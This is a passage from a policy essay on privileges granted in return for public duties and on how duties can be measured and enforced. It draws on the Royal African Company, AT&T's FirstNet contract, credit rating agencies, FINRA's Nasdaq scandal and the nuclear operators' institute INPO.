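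Smith also repeats an accusation that the committee shipped bricks and stones from England to repair Cape Coast Castle, and that they were so bad that the repaired walls had to be rebuilt from the foundations. He thought this sort of failure likely. The Exchequer official who examined the accounts knew nothing about fortification. Naval captains could inspect the forts and report to the Admiralty, but the Admiralty had no authority over the committee. For anything short of embezzlement, the worst a committee member risked was losing a badly paid post that he could hold for only three years.

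### Smith's case for a temporary monopoly

Smith made these remarks as part of a general argument in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Merchants who open a trade with a distant and dangerous country risk their own money, and if they succeed, others can follow without having taken that risk. Smith therefore thought it reasonable to reward a successful company with a monopoly for a fixed number of years, just as an inventor gets a patent. He argued that when the term ended, the government should take over any forts the trade needed, pay the company for their value, and open the trade to everyone.

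He thought a permanent monopoly was a tax on customers and on the merchants it excluded, and that the public got nothing in return because the company's employees wasted or stole the proceeds.

The charter of 1672 fails Smith's test. The Portuguese had built their first fort on the coast in the 1480s, and the English had been trading there for decades, so there was little left to open. Nor did the company need a term of a thousand years. In an invented case, opening a trade costs £100,000, the monopoly then earns £10,000 a year above an ordinary return, and investors want six per cent. They would recover their money with that return in about sixteen years. A perpetual monopoly would be worth £167,000 to them at the start and a fifty-year one £158,000, so limiting the term to fifty years would reduce the inducement very little. If the venture had only an even chance of success, the monopoly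 would have to be worth £200,000 to investors if it succeeded. No length of term would be enough, and the grantor would have to offer something else as well.

A fixed term also makes the forts cheaper to take back, because the government pays only for the walls and cannon. At the Skerries light, Trinity House had to pay for future profits as well.

Smith counts only the effects on the monarch's subjects. By that measure, opening the African trade was an improvement, because more merchants could take part and planters paid less for enslaved people. But it made things worse for Africans, because a monopolist usually keeps prices up by selling less, which in this trade meant enslaving fewer people.

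Smith expected neither form of company to look after forts well, but he judged the open company, like that of 1750, less suitable. A joint-stock company has capital to spend on forts, and its directors profit only if the company's trade does well, but they manage other people's money carelessly. In an open company, each director trades for himself and may even gain if the trade as a whole declines, because he then has fewer competitors. Such a company also has no capital beyond its fees.

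### Bad management or lost enforcement?

Some evidence supports Smith's low opinion of the Royal African Company. *Parting Companies* quotes Godolphin, a leading minister of the time, as saying that "a pack of knaves" had run it for years and cheated its investors. In 1723 the company recalled James Phipps, who ran all its business in West Africa, partly over allegations that he was trading for himself. Earlier historians dismissed those allegations, but research summarised by the Business History Conference cites two sources that make them more credible.

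Carlos and Kruse (1996), in *The decline of the Royal African Company*, offer a different explanation. They treat the company as a dominant firm that could raise the costs of its small competitors as long as the government upheld its charter. On this view, the change of king may have done more to ruin the company than any greater efficiency of small traders.

The fall from 88 to 8 per cent of the trade fits both accounts, since a badly run company would also collapse once others could lawfully compete. The cost of the forts weakens Smith's account, though. He thought it telling that the company lost to private traders even though they paid a ten per cent duty, but that duty fell far short of the estimated cost of the forts, and the company was responsible for the rest. A well-managed company might have failed under the same burden. The managers may still have run the company badly, but its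 losses are poor evidence of that.

Paul disagrees with Smith's preferred remedy more than with his diagnosis. She argues that civil servants running the forts might have kept them open after the trade had moved elsewhere, and that officers might have spent too much on walls and on fighting the neighbours. Company agents lived in the forts, so they wanted sound walls, but they also had to leave money for trade. Her argument is based on incentives, and she offers no English fort under direct government control for comparison. She also concedes that the forts' public services are hard to value.

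Paul's evidence on the number of forts is more useful for deciding how large a privilege to grant. Cape Coast and Winneba are ninety miles apart, yet by 1700 the English and Dutch had six more forts along that stretch. She thinks each nation built them to crowd out its rivals. An extra fort there did little against pirates and added little to diplomacy, but it could win the company some business. The Act of 1697–8 gave the company no reason to limit the number, because it put the duty towards every fort the company already had "or shall hereafter purchase or erect".

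## Defining the duty so that delivery can be measured: FirstNet and the credit rating agencies

The accounts of the African forts could show what was spent on them, but not how well they protected traders. Two modern American grants raise the same problem of measuring delivery. AT&T's duty to run the FirstNet emergency network can be stated in minutes of lost service and numbers of connected devices, but the credit rating agencies received a privilege without any stated duty to be accurate.

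### What AT&T received and what it owes

On 11 September 2001, some emergency radios failed inside the World Trade Center, others used incompatible frequencies, and too many people tried to talk at once. In 2012 Congress created the First Responder Network Authority, a body within the Commerce Department, to get a national broadband network built. The Authority awarded AT&T a 25-year contract in March 2017.

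Under the contract described in the Congressional Research Service's *First Responder Network (FirstNet) Authority* (2026), AT&T could earn $6.5 billion of federal money for building the network and received the use of 20 megahertz of radio spectrum, known as Band 14. Emergency users have priority on this spectrum, and AT&T can sell the spare capacity to its ordinary customers. In return, AT&T must spend $40 billion over 25 years and open its existing infrastructure to the emergency services. It must also pay the Authority $18 billion over the same period, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Eye More Oversight with FirstNet Authority Reauthorization* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *House Passes FirstNet Reauthorization Bill* (2026), published in April, reports that AT&T agreed in March to provide a further $2 billion, half of it by reducing its fees, but that the parties had not yet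 amended the contract.

Nobody can easily tell whether the Authority got a good price, because AT&T was the only competitive bidder. The $18 billion is nearly three times the federal payment, but the Authority reinvests much of it in the network AT&T runs. Inside Towers' *Commerce Department Report Critical of FirstNet Reinvestments* summarises an earlier audit, which found that the Authority could not show it was putting this money to the best use. Verizon, which sells a competing service, told senators in January 2026 that if the Authority pays for a tower, every company serving the emergency services should be able to use it. AT&T's witness said the sites were not commercially viable and existed because the emergency services needed them.

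### Targets that the parties could change

AT&T had to complete 95 per cent of its planned Band 14 coverage by March 2022 and all of it by March 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, which audits the programme. It also had to connect a set number of emergency users' devices. The Authority paid AT&T in stages as it reached these milestones. If AT&T connects too few devices in later years, it owes the Authority up to $3 billion in total.

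This design seems good because outsiders can observe coverage and connections, and the penalty continues after construction ends. But AT&T originally had to meet its targets in each state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FirstNet Modified Contract to Help AT&T Meet Milestones, Says Report* (2024), the Authority replaced these with national targets although AT&T had not met the originals, and the change helped AT&T qualify for payment. The Authority defended the changes, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the Authority had not consistently shown that it received adequate value in return. Under a national target, a surplus in one state can hide a shortfall in another, even though the surplus doesn't help firefighters in the state that fell short.

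The coverage figure also depends on how weak a signal can be and still count as coverage. The inspector general warned that Band 14 coverage might be overstated because the contract accepted much weaker signals than AT&T uses for its commercial service, according to Urgent Communications' *IG expresses concern about NPSBN Band 14 coverage*. The Authority and AT&T pointed out that emergency users also have priority on all of AT&T's commercial bands.

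A more basic problem with counting devices is that AT&T decides which users are eligible, with the help of a verification firm that it hires. A device counts only if its user belongs to an eligible body, such as a fire service, so AT&T's decisions affect what it earns and what it owes. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FirstNet Authority's Oversight of User Eligibility* (2026) found about 96,000 entries in one of AT&T's monthly reports with agency names that were wrong, missing or had no clear link to public safety. One entry appeared to be a church. The network had almost 6 million devices, so if each entry stands for one device, the entries cover under 2 per cent of them. Most may also belong to eligible users whose agency names were badly recorded.

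The FirstNet Authority asked AT&T to explain 143 users, and seven months later AT&T was still replying. The Authority looked for documents on 19 of them and found none for nine. The inspector general's staff then asked to see the documents for 20 other users, but AT&T and the Authority's lawyers advised against letting the staff attend the meeting. The staff eventually watched a one-hour session.

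A random sample of about 1,100 users would be enough to estimate the ineligible share to within three percentage points, so checking need not cost much. But the Authority's staff could see the records only in restricted sessions that AT&T arranged, and they could not take notes until January 2024. By the time of the audit, AT&T had received about $6.47 billion of the $6.5 billion, so the Authority had only half a per cent left to withhold, although the later penalties still gave it some leverage over AT&T.

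### Fifty-three minutes a year

In most of the country, AT&T must keep the network available 99.99 per cent of the time, excluding planned maintenance. That allows very little failure:

permitted outage = 0.0001 × 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 53 minutes

The Authority signed the contract without agreeing how to measure service availability. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FirstNet Authority's Oversight of Service Availability* (2026), the original monitoring plan gave the formula as "TBD", and the parties took four years to settle it. By then the Authority lacked the leverage to impose a method. The Authority said it could not have chosen a method before it knew which states would join and the network was complete. The auditors disagreed because the contract already defined many other measures. In January 2024 the Authority ordered an upgrade to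 5G, again before settling how to measure availability.

The agreed method relies on probes, devices that try to connect to the network at regular intervals. Each time, a probe tries only one cell site. AT&T supplies the readings and can move the probes without approval. The Authority had not tested the probes or even confirmed that they existed.

During the Maui wildfires of August 2023, many cell sites were down in an 11-day outage. The availability report for Hawaii did not show it because probes on Oahu cannot detect a failure on Maui. The probe data also did not show widespread outages in Florida, North Carolina and Tennessee in March of that year, which the Authority learned about from people at a conference. In February 2024 the whole national network failed for about three hours, and emergency users could not call, text or use the internet. Some malfunctioning probes still reported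 perfect service.

Three hours is more than the total outage permitted over three years. Even if a network worked perfectly for the rest of the year, its availability would be only about 99.97 per cent. The Authority nevertheless maintained that AT&T had not breached the availability measure. More than six months later, it sent AT&T a formal notice requiring correction, but it obtained no money.

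Damages would have made little difference. The contract sets them at $238,233 a day, but the Authority thinks the clause covers late completion rather than poor service. Even if the clause applied, a three-hour failure on one day would have cost AT&T less than a ten-thousandth of its federal payment.

These audits examined the Authority's oversight and did not measure the network independently, so they are weak evidence that FirstNet is unreliable in general. The Authority itself argued, correctly, that a poor report does not mean a poor network. But a grantor needs to be able to tell whether a poor report reflects a poor network in order to enforce the duty.

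Customers' choices provide some evidence outside AT&T's control. About 31,000 agencies and organisations subscribe, and they could choose Verizon or T-Mobile instead. *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the Maui fire department was not using FirstNet devices when the fires came but has since begun to adopt them. But an agency's choice shows only that it prefers AT&T to companies without Band 14, which is little evidence of whether the public gets enough in return for the spectrum.

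### An overseer that expires before the contract

Congress established the Authority for 15 years, until 22 February 2027, but AT&T's contract runs until 2042. The Government Accountability Office's *Public-Safety Broadband Network* (2022) warned that the law names nobody to take over the Authority's oversight. The spectrum licence also depends on the Authority's existence, so AT&T's use of Band 14 would be in doubt if the Authority ended.

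The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2026 that would extend the FirstNet Authority until 30 September 2037. The bill's headings include outage notifications and the submission of AT&T's contract to Congress (congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026). It would also require the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency to approve most of the Authority's actions. The bill followed a series of critical audits and an investigation that found some Authority officials had tried to block the inspector general (Communications Daily, *Commerce Inspector General Slams FirstNet Conduct, Finds Whistleblower Retaliation*, 2025). The Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, opposes moving control away from a board that must include people from public safety.

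Mollenkamp reports that the Senate had not taken up that bill or introduced its own by 12 November. At the start of December, a member of the House said ten legislative days remained in the session (Neenan, 2026, *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill*). Even if the House bill becomes law, the Authority will expire more than four years before AT&T's contract does.

### Ratings as a licence

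A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and triple-A is the safest grade. Bank regulators had relied on ratings since the 1930s, but without an official list of agencies. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, allowed brokers to hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from agencies it recognised. Other regulators later used the SEC's list of recognised agencies in their own rules.

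The SEC recognised agencies that the market already accepted, and for decades it did not formally define what recognition required. It never set a maximum default rate for triple-A bonds. No law required every issuer to buy a rating, but in practice most large issuers needed one because they would lose many regulated investors without it.

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that concern for reputation disciplines a rating agency less once a regulator attaches a legal benefit to its ratings. The agency is then selling a "regulatory licence", meaning the right to favourable treatment under the rules, as well as information. The usual defence of the agencies had been that they depended on their reputation, since investors would stop listening to an agency that was often wrong.

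Suppose a company wants to borrow $500 million (the figures are invented). Without a rating, it would pay 6 per cent interest. With a high rating, the law allows insurers and pension funds to buy its bonds, and the extra demand reduces the rate to 5.8 per cent. The rating saves the company $1 million a year, so it will pay a large fee even if investors learn nothing new from the rating. Because the regulator recognises only a few agencies, competition doesn't bring the fee down to cost. If an agency's ratings prove inaccurate, companies still buy them as long as the legal benefit remains.

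As evidence, Partnoy pointed out that the agencies prospered even though their ratings often lagged behind market prices. Orange County, California, had high ratings until shortly before its 1994 bankruptcy. He proposed that regulators use credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand over a government bond, instead of ratings.

The agencies' profits do not prove Partnoy's case, since investors may want a common grading scale whatever the law requires. Credit spreads would also have been a poor safeguard in 2006, when investors were accepting very little extra interest on triple-A mortgage securities. But his argument explains how an agency could survive a long run of bad ratings.

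### Who pays for the rating

Until about 1970, the agencies sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals, but then they began to charge the issuers. One common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share the manuals without paying, which made ratings harder to sell. Charging issuers solved this free-rider problem but gave the agencies a reason to please the companies they were grading.

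The change allowed an unusually direct test, because Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's began in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that the two agencies gave to the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is good evidence that charging issuers biases ratings upwards, at least for corporate bonds in the 1970s.

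The incentive was stronger for mortgage securities, which banks assembled from thousands of home loans. A few banks brought a large share of the agencies' business. These banks could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most lenient, and an agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash of 2008, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006, Moody's gave that rating to about 30 a day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

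A downgrade does not always lead to a default, however. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that triple-A mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost 2.3 per cent on average by the end of 2013. That loss was small given the scale of the panic, but large for bonds that investors had treated as nearly riskless. How badly the agencies failed depends on whether a rating is only a prediction of the final loss or also a commitment that the grade will be stable, and regulators had never specified which.

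The agencies said that they had given honest opinions and that few people had expected house prices to fall across the whole country. They relied on information from the issuers and did not claim to audit the loans. They also argued in court that ratings were opinions protected by the constitutional right to free speech, like a newspaper's editorials. This argument is hard to reconcile with the legal force of ratings, which regulators used to set brokers' capital requirements. The agencies had a better reply to the criticism that issuers paid them. Issuers also paid for corporate ratings, which failed on a much smaller scale, so payment by issuers cannot fully explain the failure of mortgage ratings. Investors also have a conflict of interest, because those who already hold a bond do not want it downgraded.

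### Taking the privilege back

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to replace the credit ratings in their rules with other measures of risk. It also created an office in the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year, and it exposed them to more lawsuits.

One of these changes failed almost immediately because the market depended too much on the agencies for the government to impose new terms on them. The change would have made an agency liable as an expert if an issuer quoted its rating, with the agency's consent, in the formal documents for a bond sale. The agencies refused consent. SEC rules required issuers of some asset-backed securities to disclose the ratings in those documents, so without consent they could not sell the securities. Within days the SEC announced that it would not enforce the disclosure rule, and it later extended this relief indefinitely.

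Federal regulators removed most references to ratings over the following years. But state insurance regulators still used ratings, as did many investment funds and bond indexes. When the Federal Reserve set up a programme to buy corporate bonds in March 2020, it used ratings from the major agencies to decide which companies qualified. The three largest agencies still accounted for more than nine-tenths of outstanding ratings in the early 2020s, according to SEC figures.

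This could mean that Partnoy overestimated how much the agencies owed to regulation. It could also mean that 35 years of legal backing had made their ratings so standard that the market kept using them after much of that backing was gone. The two explanations are hard to separate because the backing never disappeared completely. Either way, repealing a rule did not produce the competition that might have existed without it.

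### Writing a duty that somebody can check

A grantor should name an output that outsiders can observe, and settle the formula for measuring it before signing the contract. For a network, the clause might read: "In each county, at least 99.99 per cent of test connections must succeed in every 12-month period." For ratings, a regulator could have withdrawn recognition from an agency if more than a stated share of its triple-A bonds defaulted within five years. Either clause would need exceptions, and the supplier will argue for generous ones. But a grantor has the most bargaining power before it awards the privilege, as the Authority found when it tried to negotiate afterwards.

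Someone other than the supplier must measure delivery. The grantor can own the test devices, choose the samples and include a right to inspect records in the contract. It also has to consider who pays the measurer. A verification firm that AT&T hires has the same reason to be lenient as a rating agency that a bank hires, and so do licensed AI verifiers if developers choose and pay them.

Payment in stages works only if enough money remains at risk. A supplier motivated by profit alone will meet a requirement if

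cost of meeting it ≤ chance of detection × loss if detected

Suppose preventing a one-day failure would cost $5 million. If damages are $238,233 a day, the supplier saves money by accepting the failure, even if it is certain to be detected. If the chance of detection is one in four, the supplier must stand to lose at least $20 million when caught for prevention to be worthwhile. The risk of losing customers counts toward that loss, so the contractual penalty can be somewhat smaller. If the buyer withholds payment, the supplier must borrow until the money arrives and will ask for a higher price.

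The firm should also lose some or all of its privilege if its performance declines or stops. Fixed review dates help only if the grantor has an alternative supplier or can run the service itself. The overseer should exist for at least as long as the contract, and a long contract should let the grantor reduce the privilege without shutting down the service. For example, the Authority could have reserved the right to open the towers it funds to AT&T's competitors if AT&T repeatedly failed to perform.

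### When success means that nothing happens

An emergency network carries traffic every day, so anyone who checks can soon see its failures. Other safety functions exist to prevent rare events, such as a reactor accident or the collapse of a large bank. A year without a disaster may mean that the supplier did its job or was lucky.

If the chance of disaster is p a year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A grantor can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk is below p once this chance falls to 5 per cent, which takes about 3 ÷ p years without a disaster. For a risk of one in a hundred, that is about 300 years, longer than any contract lasts.

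Observing many similar units provides evidence about failures sooner, because a hundred reactors produce a hundred reactor-years of evidence every year. But this works only if the units fail independently. The 45,000 triple-A mortgage securities all depended on American house prices, so even with so many securities, their years of good performance amounted to little more than one test under favourable conditions.

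The grantor can instead measure preparation by counting near misses, inspecting equipment, and holding drills in which the supplier must respond to a staged failure. These measure the outcome only indirectly, and a supplier that knows the test in advance can prepare for the test alone. Surprise drills and changing test sites make that harder. Someone still has to judge whether a drill resembles a real emergency, and the people best able to judge often work for the industry being tested.

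## Having an industry police its own members: FINRA and the nuclear operators' institute

A government that lacks experts can let an industry inspect itself, since the people who understand the work are already in the industry. American securities dealers have policed one another under a federal law since 1939. The operators of American nuclear plants have done so since 1979, although no law requires it. Each industry pays for a body that inspects its members and can expel them. The dealers' body had far more legal power, yet it failed badly in the 1990s, while the nuclear body has a better record. Much of the difference comes from whether members lose or gain when one misbehaves.

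### How FINRA works

Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938 to regulate the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade shares directly with one another instead of on an exchange. The Act let dealers form an association that would write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision, and the following year they founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an AI standards body modeled on FINRA.

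At first, dealers did not have to join FINRA's predecessor. But the Maloney Act let members refuse outsiders the wholesale discounts they gave one another, so a dealer who stayed out paid the same prices as the public. Since 1983 the law has required almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so expulsion puts a firm out of business.

FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, which fund it through fees based mainly on their revenue, trading and number of brokers. It examines their books and sales practices, tests and registers individual brokers, and can fine, suspend or expel those who break its rules. Public members must outnumber industry members on its board, though the firms elect most of the industry members.

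The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, including those that alter its own structure. When FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, wanted to reorganise in July 1996, it had to file the plan as a rule change, and the SEC temporarily approved it nine days later in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing* (SEC, 1996). A firm that objects to a punishment can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. The SEC can also punish FINRA for failing to enforce the law.

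### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s the NASD also owned Nasdaq, the second largest American stock market. Dealers called market makers offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Investors bore the cost of the spread, which is the gap between the dealers' best buying and selling prices. Congress and the SEC expected competition to keep the spread small, because the average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers.

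Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined the quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. If dealers had used every eighth equally, half the quotes would have ended in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. For 70 of the stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths.

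If both prices are even eighths, the spread cannot be narrower than two eighths, or 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged quotes therefore lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

One possible innocent explanation was that traders prefer round prices because these make bargaining quicker, but Christie and Schultz found that neither this nor the amount of trading could account for the pattern. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, pointed to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best quoted price. A dealer then wins little business by quoting a better price, so spreads stay wide without collusion.

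Events after publication count against Godek's explanation, because dealers changed their quotes faster than preference trading is likely to have changed. Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using odd eighths on the 27th, and that spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day.

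Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied stocks that moved from Nasdaq to other exchanges. Spreads fell at once in stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not in the others. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers, but his comparison is still useful because both groups changed exchanges, so the change of trading system alone cannot explain the difference.

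The Justice Department found no express agreement among all the dealers, and the SEC's evidence was consistent with that. Traders treated the convention as professional etiquette, and some harassed colleagues who broke it.

### What the NASD knew

SEC investigators went through thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls between traders. The SEC's report on the NASD (1996) concluded that the association had known about the convention by 1990. At a meeting that June, a member of its Trading Committee described the convention as an "ethic", and two others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread could expect telephone calls asking why. The committee left the matter to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths, and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads, in a memo to management, which did not investigate. Two years later, Christie and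 Schultz found the same pattern in price data.

The NASD's by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on its board. Local committees of members decided whom to charge, judged the cases, and admitted or rejected new firms. Market makers dominated the committee that developed trading rules.

The NASD enforced its rules in the interests of its leading members, and tolerated conduct that made them money. It was lax with dealers who refused to trade at the prices they had quoted. Between February and December 1994, dealers reported at least 3.6 per cent of Nasdaq trades late, about 40 times the rate on the New York Stock Exchange. Yet the NASD put a lot of effort into policing firms that used an automatic system for small orders, a system that market makers disliked because it forced them to trade.

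The SEC admitted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. Its own staff had warned in a 1963 study that dealers were refusing to honour quotes and that committees of members were setting wide spreads. But the SEC opened a formal inquiry only in autumn 1994, after the academic study, the press reports and several lawsuits.

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD. Instead of paying a fine, the association promised to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement, according to the SEC's announcement of the settlement (1996). It moved regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries, gave non-industry members a majority on its main board, and agreed to use professional hearing officers in disciplinary cases. It later sold Nasdaq.

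Other rules increased competition directly. Market makers had been offering prices on private electronic networks that did not appear among Nasdaq's public quotes. From January 1997, Nasdaq had to include those prices (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb 2003). Spreads in the best-known stocks had already fallen in May 1994, two years before the NASD changed its board, so that improvement came from publicity rather than better governance.

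### Alpine's challenge

FINRA's power to expel a firm depends on the courts accepting that a private body may hold it. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. It ordered Alpine to stop and to repay more than $2.3 million. In October Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA's existence and its authority to bar firms were unconstitutional.

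FINRA then concluded that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times and had charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. In April 2023, FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Under the rules at the time, an expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

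In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far a private body can exercise government power unless a public agency has the final say. The judges thought Alpine was likely to win on this point, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. They also thought it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, because a later victory at the SEC is little use to a firm that has already closed. All three judges supported this narrow ruling but split two to one over FINRA's wider powers, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

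FINRA changed its rules so that SEC review comes before an expedited expulsion, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. On 23 April 2026 a district judge dismissed the whole case. She held that FINRA is a private body, so the president need not appoint its officers, and that it may use its powers because it is subordinate to the SEC. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that she lacked jurisdiction over Alpine's claim to a jury trial, which the firm would have to take directly to an appeals court.

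In another challenge, a broker whom FINRA had penalised asked the Supreme Court in October 2026 to consider whether FINRA can impose fines through its own disciplinary procedure, according to *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026).

The Alpine rulings leave FINRA's power largely intact but slow its use. A firm that is overcharging its customers can now carry on while the SEC reviews an expedited expulsion. Close public supervision makes a private power to expel lawful, so the agency supervising any similar body needs enough staff to review cases quickly.

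### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards and said the industry should also set and police its own standards. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Its board consists of senior executives from those companies, nearly all of them chief executives, and outsiders sit only on an advisory council. Members' dues provide most of its money. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or slightly under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors.

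*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO inspects nuclear plants. INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies just for that inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take up to two more to write and review their findings. They watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, and they avoid checklists because these encourage staff to tick boxes. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

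INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and most of the others had a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

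The public never sees these grades. Secrecy probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO marks generously, or testing its claim that its standards have risen while the number of plants in the top two grades has stayed roughly constant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

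### Insurance and the federal regulator

Plant owners insure their own sites with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company. NEIL's staff read INPO's inspection results at INPO's offices, and NEIL charges lower premiums to plants with the best grades. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and in practice NEIL's board would soon discuss cancelling the company's cover. Federal rules require owners to carry about $1 billion of this insurance, if they can get it on reasonable terms, or to show equivalent protection, so leaving INPO could put a plant's licence at risk. INPO can suspend a member that ignores it, but by 2007 it had never needed to.

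The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the plants itself, and can shut them down. INPO makes sure that the NRC learns of any defect that the law requires a plant to report. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In some cases, though, the NRC had not issued a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

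The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC work together. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but after two years of pressure from other companies the plant was still running. The NRC ordered it to shut in 1987, partly because of INPO's concerns. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it, and several of the owner's top managers lost their jobs. *Changing Business as Usual* treats this as the moment when INPO proved its strength, although it took a federal order to close the plant.

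### Why the operators accepted it

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees attributes INPO's success to the operators' dependence on one another. The public and politicians are likely to blame a meltdown on nuclear power in general, so the worst-run plant threatens the future of all the others. Officials told Rees that before 1979 each company had behaved like an "island unto itself".

The law also ties reactor owners together financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more public harm than the plant's own liability insurance covers, all the other reactor owners must help pay for the rest. The most they can owe is now more than $150 million per reactor.

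The 26 member companies paid an average of about $3.8 million each towards INPO's 2010 budget. If a meltdown at another company's plant would cost a member $1 billion (an invented figure) in lost output, new regulation and contributions, INPO would need to reduce the yearly chance of such a meltdown by 0.38 percentage points to justify that member's dues. Most of the companies were also regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost few customers by sharing information with other operators.

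### What the performance figures show

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level. INPO published these figures to describe its own success, but operators also report output and shutdowns to the government, so there is little doubt that performance improved.

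It is much less clear how much of the improvement in safety INPO caused. All the operators joined at once, so there is no group of similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together for later improvements. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers evidence that plants became safer because the industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since 1954.

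INPO also had an easier task than many safety bodies because following its advice often made its members money. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the rise in output from 63 to 91 per cent of capacity adds about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed $30 per megawatt-hour, that is around $74 million, compared with dues of under $1 million. Members would have less reason to listen to a body whose safety rules reduced their output.

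The figures are even weaker evidence about disasters. In the three decades after Three Mile Island, roughly 100 American reactors ran for a total of about 3,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. By the 3 ÷ p rule for rare events, that record gives 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk per reactor was below about one in a thousand. The NRC's benchmark for serious core damage is one in ten thousand. Confirming that reactors meet it would take 30,000 reactor-years without such damage, or three centuries with 100 reactors.

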